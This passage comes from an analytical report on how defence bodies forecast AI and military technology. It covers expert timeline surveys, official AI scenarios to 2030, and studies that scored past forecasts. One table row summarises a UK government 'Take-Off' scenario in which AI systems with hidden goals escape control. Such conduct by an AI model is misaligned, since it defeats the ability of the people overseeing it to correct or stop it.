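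This kind of reasoning leads O'Hanlon to expect little from most hardware and a lot from anything that depends on computers.

| Technology | What O'Hanlon expected between 2020 and 2040 |
|---|---|
| AI and big data | High odds of major breakthroughs |
| Computers | Rapid progress, even if chips improve more slowly than before |
| Robotics | Dramatic improvement, including swarms that work as sensors and weapons |
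| Chemical sensors | Gradual progress towards cheaper and more portable detectors |
| Sonar | Gradual progress, mainly from better signal processing |
| Engines | Gains of perhaps 2 to 5 per cent in each of a dozen or so elements |
| Armour | Wider use of recent inventions, roughly matched by better weapons against it |
| Ships | Little change in speed, which is close to that of warships a century ago |

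Physics helps much less with AI, because no simple equation gives the limit of what a program can learn. The rating has to rest on the literature and the experts, and O'Hanlon reports very little from either. He notes that Pentagon spending on AI, big data, quantum computing and related work rose from $5.6 billion to $7.4 billion between 2012 and 2017. His footnote for the claim that major breakthroughs are likely cites one magazine article, James Somers's "Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?" Somers argued that almost all recent progress in AI depended on a single idea from the 1980s, which is a reason to doubt that breakthroughs would continue. O'Hanlon's forecast could still be right, but readers can't work out how he arrived at it.

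O'Hanlon took his most specific forecast about autonomous weapons from General Paul Selva. In 2016 Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American armed forces, said the United States might be about a decade away from being able to build a robot that decides when to shoot and whom to kill, though it had no plans to do so. In *Military Innovation and Technological Change* (2022), O'Hanlon wrote that such a robot was "likely still close to a decade away". This moved the expected date from about 2026 to about 2032, and O'Hanlon did not explain the change.

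His forecast for warfare as a whole is even less definite. In 2018, O'Hanlon wrote that a military revolution "may really happen this time", but also that the combined advances "may or may not" amount to one. In *Putting the digital revolution in context* (Defense News, 2021), he doubted that it would match the changes of the Second World War era, partly because nuclear weapons would still deter major powers. By 2022, he held that digital technology would drive any revolution that came before 2040. That forecast would be wrong only if a revolution came from another field, such as biology.

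### How O'Hanlon's forecasts for 2020 turned out

Few people who write long-range assessments publicly check their earlier work. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018), O'Hanlon set out to "grade my own homework" by comparing his forecasts from 2000 with what had happened since.

| Grade in 2000 | Technologies | O'Hanlon's verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
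| Revolutionary | 2 | Both revolutionary |
| High | 8 | One revolutionary, seven moderate |
| Moderate | 19 | Two high, 17 moderate |

He judges that 19 of the 29 grades were right and considers the estimates mostly correct. He identified computer hardware and software as the two areas of revolutionary change when many American strategists expected a much broader revolution. But none of the eight "high" grades was right. Someone who had graded every technology "moderate" would have been right 24 times, though that forecast would have missed the revolutionary change in computers and been useless for deciding where to invest.

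Robotics was the only technology graded "high" that should have been graded higher. O'Hanlon gives two reasons for the mistake. He had looked at each technology separately, so he did not foresee that small, cheap computers would combine with other miniature parts to make drones far more capable. The wars after the attacks of 11 September 2001 then gave the American armed forces urgent reasons to use drones. He also failed to anticipate how vulnerable the armed forces would become to cyberattack as they relied more on computers.

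Rating technologies separately is likely to cause the same problem with AI, since many of its military uses depend on sensors, communications and vehicles. An analyst could grade each of these correctly and still miss their combined effect. The exercise provides no direct evidence about forecasts of AI, because AI was not one of the 29 categories in 2000. It is also limited because the forecaster was the judge, and no agreed measure separates high progress from moderate progress.

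### RAND's leading applications for 2020

Silberglitt, Antón, Howell and Wong wrote RAND's *The Global Technology Revolution 2020* (2006) for the National Intelligence Council. They also made separate ratings, but of 56 practical applications instead of whole fields. They assessed whether each application would be technically possible by 2020, whether people would be likely to adopt it, and how many areas of life it would affect.

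The 16 highest-rated technologies included cheap solar energy, genetically modified crops, water filters, targeted drugs, hybrid vehicles, wireless communications for rural areas, wearable computers, radio tags on goods, and sensors in most public places. AI was not on the list. Several of the technologies would collect or transmit information, but none was a machine that interprets it.

The study's design explains part of the omission. AI is a means to many applications, so a list of applications can include its results without naming it. Better medical diagnosis, which was on the list, may be an example. But reliable automatic translation could have been listed as an application in its own right. The more likely explanation is that few people expected much from AI at the time. NISTEP's 2005 survey in Japan had only one AI topic, and the consultants who chose six disruptive technologies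 for the National Intelligence Council in 2008 also left AI out.

### When several reports repeat one source

FutureScout's 32 forecasts came from only 25 publishers. Four were by Deloitte, three by NATO, and two each by the UK Ministry of Defence and the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. One of the NATO reports was an interim update of another. FutureScout still counted each report with detailed technology forecasts as a separate vote.

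Different publishers can also repeat the same estimate. In NATO's 2020 assessment, Reding and Eaton repeated the claim that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. The figure comes from *Sizing the Prize* (2017) by PwC, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on AI. PwC used an economic model to estimate that AI could make world output up to 14 per cent higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be. It attributed $6.6 trillion of the gain to productivity and $9.1 trillion to consumers buying more and better products.

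PwC's $15.7 trillion is an upper estimate of extra output in 2030 alone, although "by 2030" makes it sound like a total built up over many years. It also depends on PwC's assumptions about how quickly companies would adopt AI and how customers would respond. The figure comes from a single model, so quoting it in more defence reports adds no new evidence, and its appearance in a NATO report doesn't mean that NATO's scientists tested it.

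The US Army's page on robotics may also count one estimate twice. It cites a finding by two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne, that machines could eliminate 47 per cent of jobs, and a European Commission forecast that almost 50 per cent of jobs could be automated in 20 years. The second figure may be the first rounded up, in which case it adds no independent support. Frey and Osborne had estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. The Army's analysts left out that the estimate covered only the United States, and they described a high risk of automation as possible elimination.

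Assessments also borrow methods from one another. The Brookings scale that NATO adapted to rate impact is O'Hanlon's.

| Grade | O'Hanlon | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | A few per cent, or at most a couple of tens of per cent | 10 to 50 per cent |
| High | Perhaps 50 to 100 per cent | 50 to 100 per cent |
| Revolutionary | Armed forces can do important tasks they cannot now even attempt | More than 100 per cent, or something people thought impractical or impossible |

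NATO also borrowed O'Hanlon's disclaimer that his terms were "subjective and somewhat imprecise", but it made the top grade easier to reach. Software that lets a headquarters plan three times as fast counts as revolutionary on NATO's scale, while on O'Hanlon's it would also have to make some new task possible. A shared scale is less of a problem than a shared estimate, because NATO's experts still chose the grades themselves, but it can make two assessments look more comparable than they are.

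Similarly, Reding and Eaton relied on Gartner's hype charts, and FutureScout counted Gartner's list of trends among the 32 forecasts. NATO also supplied three of the Army's sources, so a later NATO report that cited the Army's ranking as outside confirmation would partly be citing NATO's own opinions.

One analyst's work can look like a consensus when several publications repeat it. In June 2020 the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited body in Germany, published an abridged version of the Brookings forecast, O'Hanlon's *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (2020). The Defense News article and the 2022 Brookings paper repeat much of the same analysis. Someone counting reports as FutureScout did could have found four sources predicting faster military change by 2040, all by O'Hanlon.

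### What pooling can still do

Combining forecasts can reduce error even when some of them share sources. Suppose ten reports estimate when armies will use a certain AI system, and each is typically wrong by ten years in one direction or the other. If their errors are independent, many cancel out, and the average is typically wrong by about 3.2 years (10/√10). If five reports copy one source and five copy another, the average contains only two judgements and is typically wrong by about 7.1 years (10/√2), which is still better than relying on one report.

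Most real syntheses probably fall between these cases, because authors read more than one source and adjust what they borrow. But errors in dates can cancel only if someone averages the dates, and FutureScout counted mentions instead. Its ranking did gain breadth, because 30 reports are less likely to miss a whole subject than one analyst working alone. O'Hanlon, for example, largely overlooked cyberattacks in 2000.

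Several forecasts can all miss AI if the forecasters share the same assumptions. RAND's researchers, the consultants of 2008 and NISTEP's panels used different methods, but all of them gave AI little or no place in their forecasts between 2005 and 2010. Adding more lists from those years would probably have made the omission seem more justified.

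## How the assumed AI dates compare with specialist AI forecasts

Most people who write strategic assessments are not AI specialists, so when they misjudge a date they may only be repeating what specialists believed at the time. Researchers have polled specialists since the 1970s about when machines will match humans. The answers give some idea of what NATO, the US intelligence agencies and the UK Ministry of Defence could have learned from specialists when they wrote their assessments.

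Early polls were small. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. Most thought human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

Forty years later, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked four groups when there would be an even chance of a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040, but a few very late answers pulled the mean up to 2081. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and nobody could offset the late answers with a year in the past. The median was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 2050 among members of the Greek AI association. The conference attendees probably expect AGI sooner than most of their colleagues.

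### The large surveys of machine-learning researchers

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and colleagues surveyed a broader group. In 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. They asked most of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked the others about jobs.

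Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. This method accounts for each person's uncertainty, which a Delphi survey can't do if it asks only for a single year.

The team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023.

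| Survey | Answers to the question about tasks | Even odds that machines can do all tasks | Years away | Even odds that machines can do all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which reviews these surveys, gives 2050 as the 2022 date for the tasks question. That must be a mistake, because it also reports that the date then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, which would make the 2022 date 2060.

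The forecast date for all tasks hardly changed in the first six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the second and third surveys. But in 2023 Grace and colleagues also invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, so part of the change may come from who answered.

A different survey from late 2019 suggests that researchers were not moving towards earlier dates before the chatbots arrived. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Among those who had also been surveyed in 2016, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

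The results of all these surveys depend on who chooses to reply, and almost four fifths of the researchers contacted in 2016 did not reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such samples may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field, in which case the profession as a whole would give later dates.

### All tasks or all jobs

The last two dates in each row of the table are 69 to 104 years apart, although the two questions should have almost the same answer. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job.

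Slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider only what would be feasible, not whether anyone would use it. Some may have forgotten the instruction. Respondents may also imagine a very intelligent machine when asked about "every task", but when asked about "every job", go through a list of occupations until they find one that seems impossible to automate.

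The wording of the question can change the advice a ministry would draw from the survey. In the earlier example of a headquarters redesign, preparing was worth the money if the probability that AI could do most staff work by 2035 was above 20 per cent. The 2023 respondents gave a 10 per cent chance that machines could do all tasks by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives 26 per cent by 2035, which would favour preparing. But when the question was about all jobs, the respondents' estimate did not reach 10 per cent until 2037, which would favour waiting. Staff work is much easier to automate than every human task or job, so both figures are probably too low for this decision. Still, a ministry that saw only one of them would be far too confident about what AI researchers think.

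### The assessments beside the surveys

The next table pairs each assessment with the last survey that researchers conducted before the assessment was published. The final column uses the survey question about tasks, which is closest to most definitions of AGI.

| Assessment | Position on human-level AI | Last survey before it | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, 2017 | Peak disruption at least 20 years away | 2016 | 2061 |
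| *Global Strategic Trends*, 2018 | Machines will reason, plan and learn, no date | 2016 | 2061 |
| Reding and Eaton, 2020 | AGI unlikely within 20 years | Late 2019 | 2060 |
| ODNI, 2021 | Arrival of AGI "unclear" | Late 2019 | 2060 |
| Reding and colleagues, 2023 | No date for AGI, "advanced AI" in 2035 or later | 2022 | 2060 |
| *GST 7*, 2024 | AI that develops itself is "not an implausible development" | 2023 | 2047 |
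| NATO Science & Technology Organization, 2025 | Effects of AGI "if" developers build it | 2023 | 2047 |

Reding and Eaton's judgement is a good summary of specialist opinion. The results of the 2019 survey were published too late for them to use, but they could have read those from 2016, when respondents gave a 10 per cent chance by 2025 and a 50 per cent chance by 2061. A straight line between those two points gives about 27 per cent by 2040, so "unlikely" is a fair description.

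A straight line through the 2023 survey's figures gives 46 per cent by 2045, the end date of NATO's latest edition. If NATO had repeated in 2025 that AGI was unlikely within 20 years, the claim would have been much harder to defend than before, because it would have been more confident than AI researchers were. NATO gave no view, so there is no forecast to compare with theirs.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people predict events and can change their answers at any time, had moved further by then. According to *Futures with Digital Minds*, their median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. They are not a sample of AI researchers and may have overreacted to the news, but the change was too large for someone writing about the next 20 years to ignore.

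The Ministry of Defence had less excuse for leaving AGI out of *GST 7*, because another part of the British government had published expert forecasts of its arrival almost a year earlier. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) drew on more than 50 experts, whose estimates for the first AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never. Several experts at the leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. The paper also noted that many of the people who predict AGI soon have a commercial interest in it, while outside experts usually can't examine the newest models.

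That range is wide enough to support ODNI's use of "unclear". But a planner can also learn from it that some of the best-informed people expected AGI before a new aircraft could enter service, while others thought it would never happen.

Disagreement was just as visible in a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions a panel of AI experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The panel also estimated the chance that AI would by 2040 solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems. A quarter of the experts put it at 81 per cent and another quarter at 30 per cent.

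### Official scenarios to 2030

Governments have also published work on AI alone, nearly all of it with a much shorter horizon. The British government's 2023 paper included five scenarios for 2030, which the Government Office for Science built from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

Five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each give 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most varied and informative. In one of these five scenarios, AI disappoints. In another, fairly narrow systems put many people out of work, and in a third, freely available AI agents surprise the world in the late 2020s.

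*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, takes a narrower approach. Its four scenarios differ in how fast AI capability improves, and each has a historical parallel.

| Scenario | The best AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much help | Speed of passenger aircraft, flat since about 1960 |
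| Progress slows | Useful assistants for clearly defined tasks of hours or days | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law, with chips doubling in power about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, where costs fell ever faster from 2000 to 2020 |

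Hobbs and colleagues scored each scenario on nine abilities, including language, creativity, memory and handling objects, with 5 meaning roughly human level. They gave the best systems of late 2024 a 2 or 3 on every ability. In the fastest scenario, systems reach 5 on seven abilities by 2030 but only 4 on the two that involve the physical world. This matters to armed forces because an AI that plans operations as well as any officer might still be bad at repairing equipment.

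They assigned no probabilities to the four scenarios and found the evidence too weak to rule any of them out. The nine specialists they interviewed, too few to represent the field, mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues" but thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was among the nine. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence that uses the same four scenarios and gives the clearest explanation of why this work stops at 2030. Progress has depended on computing power, data and better algorithms. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Analysts checked this trend against the supply of chips, energy and data, and found that it could continue until about 2030. After that, shortages of any of these, or of money, could slow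 it.

The figures are rough even for these few years. The review gives the growth in computing power for the largest models by 2030 as 125-fold in one place and about 3,000-fold in another. Fivefold annual growth produces the first figure after three years (5³) and the second after five (5⁵), so the difference may come from the choice of starting date. Researchers also cannot reliably predict which abilities a given amount of computing power will produce.

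Even scenarios with a short horizon can go out of date. In the OECD scenario in which AI progress stalls, AI systems in mid-2030 complete software tasks that take a human expert four hours, with a 50 per cent success rate. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025. By the time they published in February 2026, the research organisation METR estimated that AI systems could already complete tasks of about 12 hours at that success rate, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

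That publication, from June 2026, updates the British scenarios, and it no longer includes a future in which AI stays roughly as it is. Even the lowest capability score now stands for systems substantially better than those of 2026. The five new scenarios follow three paths:

| Path by 2030 | Scenarios | Main difference between them |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | How freely available AI is, and how much harm and disruption follows |
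| AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Whether AI mainly helps workers or replaces them |
| AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Only one scenario, in which AI systems with hidden goals escape control |

Pairing scenarios in this way separates what AI can do from what happens as a result. The team also made the effect on jobs a sixth uncertainty, so that readers would not confuse it with how widely people use AI. But in the scenarios, the team generally assumed that more capable AI leads to more use. The Government Office for Science admits that law, culture or limited access could prevent this.

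Britain's health department has adapted three of the scenarios for its own planning. It treated highly capable AI as given and varied how well the health service could deploy and control it. A defence ministry could do the same, but would need a longer horizon. Each British scenario includes a short outlook to 2040, which is much less detailed than the main text. In the Slow Burn outlook, for example, a later breakthrough may surprise institutions that have got used to slow progress.

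Stopping at 2030 also hides a disagreement about the 2040s that matters to long-range planners. Some of the specialists Hobbs and colleagues consulted expected slow progress until 2030 but still thought AI would match people in later decades. Others doubted it would do so even then, though they could agree with the first group on a scenario for 2030.

### Where experts still disagreed in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little agreement among experts on which of the OECD's four paths AI would follow, even over the next few years. Some expected current training methods to plateau, or shortages of data and energy to slow progress.

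Others expected progress to speed up because better AI systems would improve AI research, which would produce still better systems.

Much of the disagreement about dates is about how strong this feedback would be. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 per cent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting all kinds of events. The forecasters' estimates rose to 18 per cent if AI systems could beat human researchers on projects that take a month. Sceptics about the feedback point out that experiments take time and computing power, however quickly an AI can write the code.

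The Government Office for Science advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI, because it has no agreed definition and AI could transform society before anyone builds it. The Office expects AI to approach human performance in some strategically important fields within the next few years, sooner than in others. A defence ministry could therefore ask when AI will be able to do particular kinds of staff work, which is an easier question than when it will be able to do everything.

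Experts also disagree about how quickly organisations will use what AI can do. Software developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of their release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But medical systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into hospitals and doctor training. Some researchers expect such delays to shrink once organisations see clear gains from AI. Others argue that organisations and regulators need years to adapt, however fast the technology improves.

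If the timing of AI's effects depends mainly on how quickly organisations adapt, a defence ministry would learn more from estimates of how long it takes to test AI, buy it and train people to use it than from a date for AGI. The large surveys don't provide these estimates, because Grace and colleagues asked only what machines would be able to do.

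## Studies that scored past long-range technology forecasts

Researchers have checked long-range technology forecasts whose dates have passed, though forecasts about AI in 2040 cannot be checked yet. The studies' headline results range from 14 to 89 per cent correct. Some forecasters were more accurate than others, but much of the range comes from differences in the studies' scoring rules.

### A hundred innovations for 2000 and 81 military technologies for 2020

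In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002) had a panel review the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* and found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time.

The eight panellists rated each forecast from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 "not yet", and 5 an absurd prediction. Albright averaged the ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The rule is strict, because a forecast rated 2 by seven panellists and 3 by the eighth averages 2.125 and fails.

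The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst-rated. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. He finds them overconfident even on a milder reading, in which they thought only that each innovation had a good chance of happening.

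*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), the later and better-known military study, gives a much higher figure. It took 81 statements about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a US Army project, a war novel by an Army intelligence officer, and the book by Michael O'Hanlon that he later graded himself. O'Hanlon's book supplied 33, more than any other source.

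Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, anywhere in the world, it had reached TRL 8, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. They did not require TRL 9 because that level requires proof in real missions, which depends on whether there is a war, and technology forecasters are not trying to predict wars. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". Each statement got at least four scores. Where the scores differed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view rather than the average, giving extra weight to the assessors who knew the field best.

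| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score, with partial credit | 76% |
| Statements at least half true | 66 of 81 (81%) |
| Statements more than half true | 59 of 81 (73%) |
| Statements that pointed to a promising line of research | 72 of 81 (89%) |

Kott and Perconti highlight the first, second and fourth of these. The 73 per cent comes from counts they used in a statistical test. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), which restates their findings for the alliance's staff college, puts the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition, though the same data also support a slightly lower figure.

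The 89 per cent figure is the weakest of the four. A statement only had to concern a field with significant advances and active research investment to count, and Kott and Perconti, who were the chief scientist and the director of the Army Research Laboratory, judged this themselves. A field can attract money for decades because people believe a forecast, even if it is wrong. The electromagnetic gun, which fires a projectile with electric current instead of explosives, had already received research funding for many years.

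The five sources disagreed, so some of their forecasts had to be wrong. For example, O'Hanlon wrote that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms by 2020, while the novel had one firing from an aircraft. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "X may be possible if research succeeds" became "X will be available by 2020". That probably made the forecasters look less careful than they were.

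### Why forecasts about computers do better

Both studies found that forecasts about information technology were much more accurate than forecasts about other fields. Albright's panel judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, but no more than about half in any of the eight other fields, which ranged from transport to health. Kott and Perconti found a smaller difference.

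| Category in Kott and Perconti | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 95% |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 94% |
| Command and control | 81% |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 75% |
| Protection | 67% |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 66% |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 50% |

The first three categories together average 87 per cent and the other four 65 per cent. Kott and Perconti calculate that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time if half-true statements count as correct, and 3.5 per cent of the time if they don't. Some of the informational statements were very easy to get right, though, such as the general prediction that armies would make wide use of computers on the battlefield.

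Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. The speed of the trend probably matters too, because a forecaster can be quite wrong about the engineering of a fast-moving technology and still get the decade nearly right. With chip performance doubling every two years or so, a forecaster who underestimates by a factor of ten how much performance a new use needs will predict it less than seven years too early. For guns, tanks and similar weapons, Kott found that a measure of striking energy relative to a system's weight has doubled about every 15 years since the 1830s. At that rate, the same mistake would make the forecast about 50 years too early.

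Extrapolating chip trends helps forecast AI only as far as AI depends on computing power. A forecaster in 1995 could extend those trends to 2020, but could not use them to tell how much computing a machine would need to translate a document well, or whether the algorithms of the day could do it.

### Experts on whether, trends on when

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye and colleagues used a much harder test, scoring the date as well as the event. They worked for the Tauri Group, a consultancy now called BryceTech, and had checked about 300 forecasts for the Pentagon. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened and the predicted year was off by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast period. For example, a forecast made in 1990 that an event would happen in 2000 was successful if it happened between 1997 and 2003.

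Kott and Perconti report that about 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those looking 11 years or more ahead. Fye and colleagues dropped the few forecasts beyond 20 years as outliers, so even the 14 per cent figure is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts are at 25 or 30 years.

The researchers compared nine attributes of the forecasts. According to the website New Space Economy, these included the maturity and complexity of the technology, the country the forecast came from and the type of publication. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts about computers and robots were also more accurate than others, but the researchers could not explain why from the data.

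Forecasters who used quantitative methods, such as extending a trend in cost or performance, predicted dates most accurately. Expert forecasts had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened. This is plausible because experts know which problems look solvable and who is working on them, but dates also depend on budgets, suppliers and regulators. However, forecasters can extend a trend only where someone has measured it, and well-measured technologies may be easier to date. Since forecasters didn't choose their methods at random, part of the apparent advantage of extending trends could come from the technologies they used it for.

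The consultancy repeated the exercise twice. New Space Economy reports that, in 2012 work for the Pentagon, the consultancy verified 1,055 technology forecasts and again found that short-range forecasts did best. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, then commissioned a study of forecasts at least ten years ahead to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) drew 769 forecasts from 16 documents on technology, population, energy, the economy and other subjects. The documents included Gordon and Helmer's Delphi study, Kahn and Wiener's book and an early edition of *Global Trends*. Mullins could verify only 435 of the forecasts and analysed 423.

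Forecasts based on trends were again more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and economic forecasts were the least accurate. Events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later. But this time the horizon made no difference to accuracy, and forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did as well as forecasts for ten.

The equal success rates mean that the longer forecasts were much less precise, because the 30 per cent rule allows a ten-year forecast an error of three years in either direction and a 30-year forecast an error of nine. The study also had no forecasts shorter than ten years to compare with, so it doesn't contradict the finding that accuracy drops beyond ten years.

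### Twenty forecasts under five rules

An example with invented numbers shows how much the rules matter. Suppose that someone published twenty forecasts in 2000 about technologies that would exist in 2020, and that assessors look back at the end of 2026.

| What happened | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Arrived in full between 2014 and 2020 | 6 |
| Arrived in full before 2014 | 3 |
| Arrived in full between 2021 and 2026 | 2 |
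| Arrived in part by 2020, and still only in part | 3 |
| Never arrived | 2 |
| Too vague to judge | 4 |

The forecasts look 20 years ahead, so the 30 per cent rule accepts anything from 2014 to 2026.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Any progress by 2026, vague items dropped | 14 of 16 | 88% |
| At least partly true by 2020, vague items dropped | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| Half credit for partly true by 2020, vague items dropped | 10.5 of 16 | 66% |
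| Fully true and within six years of 2020, vague items dropped | 8 of 16 | 50% |
| The same, with vague items counted as misses | 8 of 20 | 40% |

A critic could accurately report that 40 per cent of the forecasts were right, and a supporter could just as accurately report 88 per cent. Generous assessors could also count the four vague forecasts as having come true, as people often do. The second rule would then give 16 of 20, or 80 per cent.

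The treatment of early arrivals explains much of the gap between Kott and Perconti's 76 per cent and Fye and colleagues' 14 per cent. The 1991 novel has drones scouting for ground forces in 2020. That was already commonplace by 2008, so the statement easily meets Kott and Perconti's rule. It would be a miss under the 30 per cent rule, because a 29-year forecast for 2020 fails if the event comes before about 2011. Partial credit explains less of the gap, because 71 of the 81 statements scored exactly 0 or 1.

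Either rule can be appropriate, depending on how the forecast is used. A ministry deciding whether to fund research on scouting drones can accept that they may arrive earlier than forecast, but a ministry that has to protect its troops from an enemy's drones needs to know if they will arrive ten years sooner.

None of the five rules accounts for technologies the forecasters left out. If six other important technologies also arrived in full by 2020, the forecasters named only nine of the 15 that did, or 60 per cent. The middle category in the checks of Japan's Delphi surveys, "partly realised", does not account for omissions either.

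### Neural networks and robots in the US Army's STAR 21

One review did count omissions. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, completed STAR 21, a study for the US Army that forecast technology about 15 years ahead, with a separate section covering about 30 years ahead. Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) reviewed it for the National Defense University in *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21 Report*. They interviewed senior Army scientists and sorted 104 topics into five groups. Their lists have 106 entries because neural networks and one type of laser each appear twice.

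| Verdict in 2008 | Entries | Examples from computing, AI and robotics |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 28 | Speech and natural language technology, speed of computers |
| Progress underestimated | 6 | Distributed processing, computer memory |
| Progress overestimated | 27 | Neural networks, automated target recognition |
| Wrong | 23 | Neural networks, walking and leaping robots |
| Missed | 22 | The internet and personal computers, robots for bomb disposal |

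About a quarter of the entries are in the first row. The share rises to a third without the omissions, which the other studies don't count, and to 40 per cent if the underestimated technologies also count as right, as they would under Kott and Perconti's rule. Lyons and colleagues gave the study a C overall, although the grades for its 19 sections average almost midway between a B and a C.

The section on computing, AI and robotics also got a C. Lyons and colleagues approved of its forecasts on speech, natural language and battlefield networks. They found that expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists write down, had not progressed as predicted. They wrote that neural networks, the method behind deep learning, "have not taken hold, at least not in the Army". Automated target recognition was also behind schedule, because the Army could obtain images but had no good way to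 interpret them.

Deep learning took off four years later, and image recognition was one of the first things it transformed. The 2008 verdict was right about the date but too harsh on the technology. If the forecast date was 2007, 15 years after the study, and neural networks arrived in 2012, the forecast was five years early. Under the 30 per cent rule, an error of up to four and a half years would have been acceptable. Whether the forecast counts as "wrong" or "about right" therefore depends on a difference of six months and on the year it was assessed.

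Lyons and colleagues also applied a narrower test than Kott and Perconti, who accepted a technology from any country. The reviewers often marked a forecast down because the Army was not using the resulting technology. That is reasonable for an Army study, but it mixes capability with adoption. The AI section also had a thinner review than most. Lyons, a former director of the Army Research Laboratory, graded it with one colleague from the university's research centre, while specialists from Army laboratories graded the others.

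The forecasts about robots were wrong about the kind of robot more than about the timing. STAR 21 expected military robots to develop along the lines of the smart mine, a weapon that waits for a target and attacks it, but soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan needed machines to deal with roadside bombs and look inside caves. The National Research Council's panel had expected robots but had not foreseen those wars, much as O'Hanlon had underestimated drones.

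The Army's panel seems to have omitted the internet because of bad timing. An Air Force study finished in 1995 covered the internet, wireless networks and handheld satellite navigation. By then the public was already using web browsers, so the Air Force's experts could observe a change that the Army's panel would have had to predict. Lyons and colleagues doubt that anyone can see much beyond five years in some fast-moving technologies. They recommend repeating such studies at least every ten years and handling the fast-moving fields together.

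### Selection, hindsight and the missing baseline

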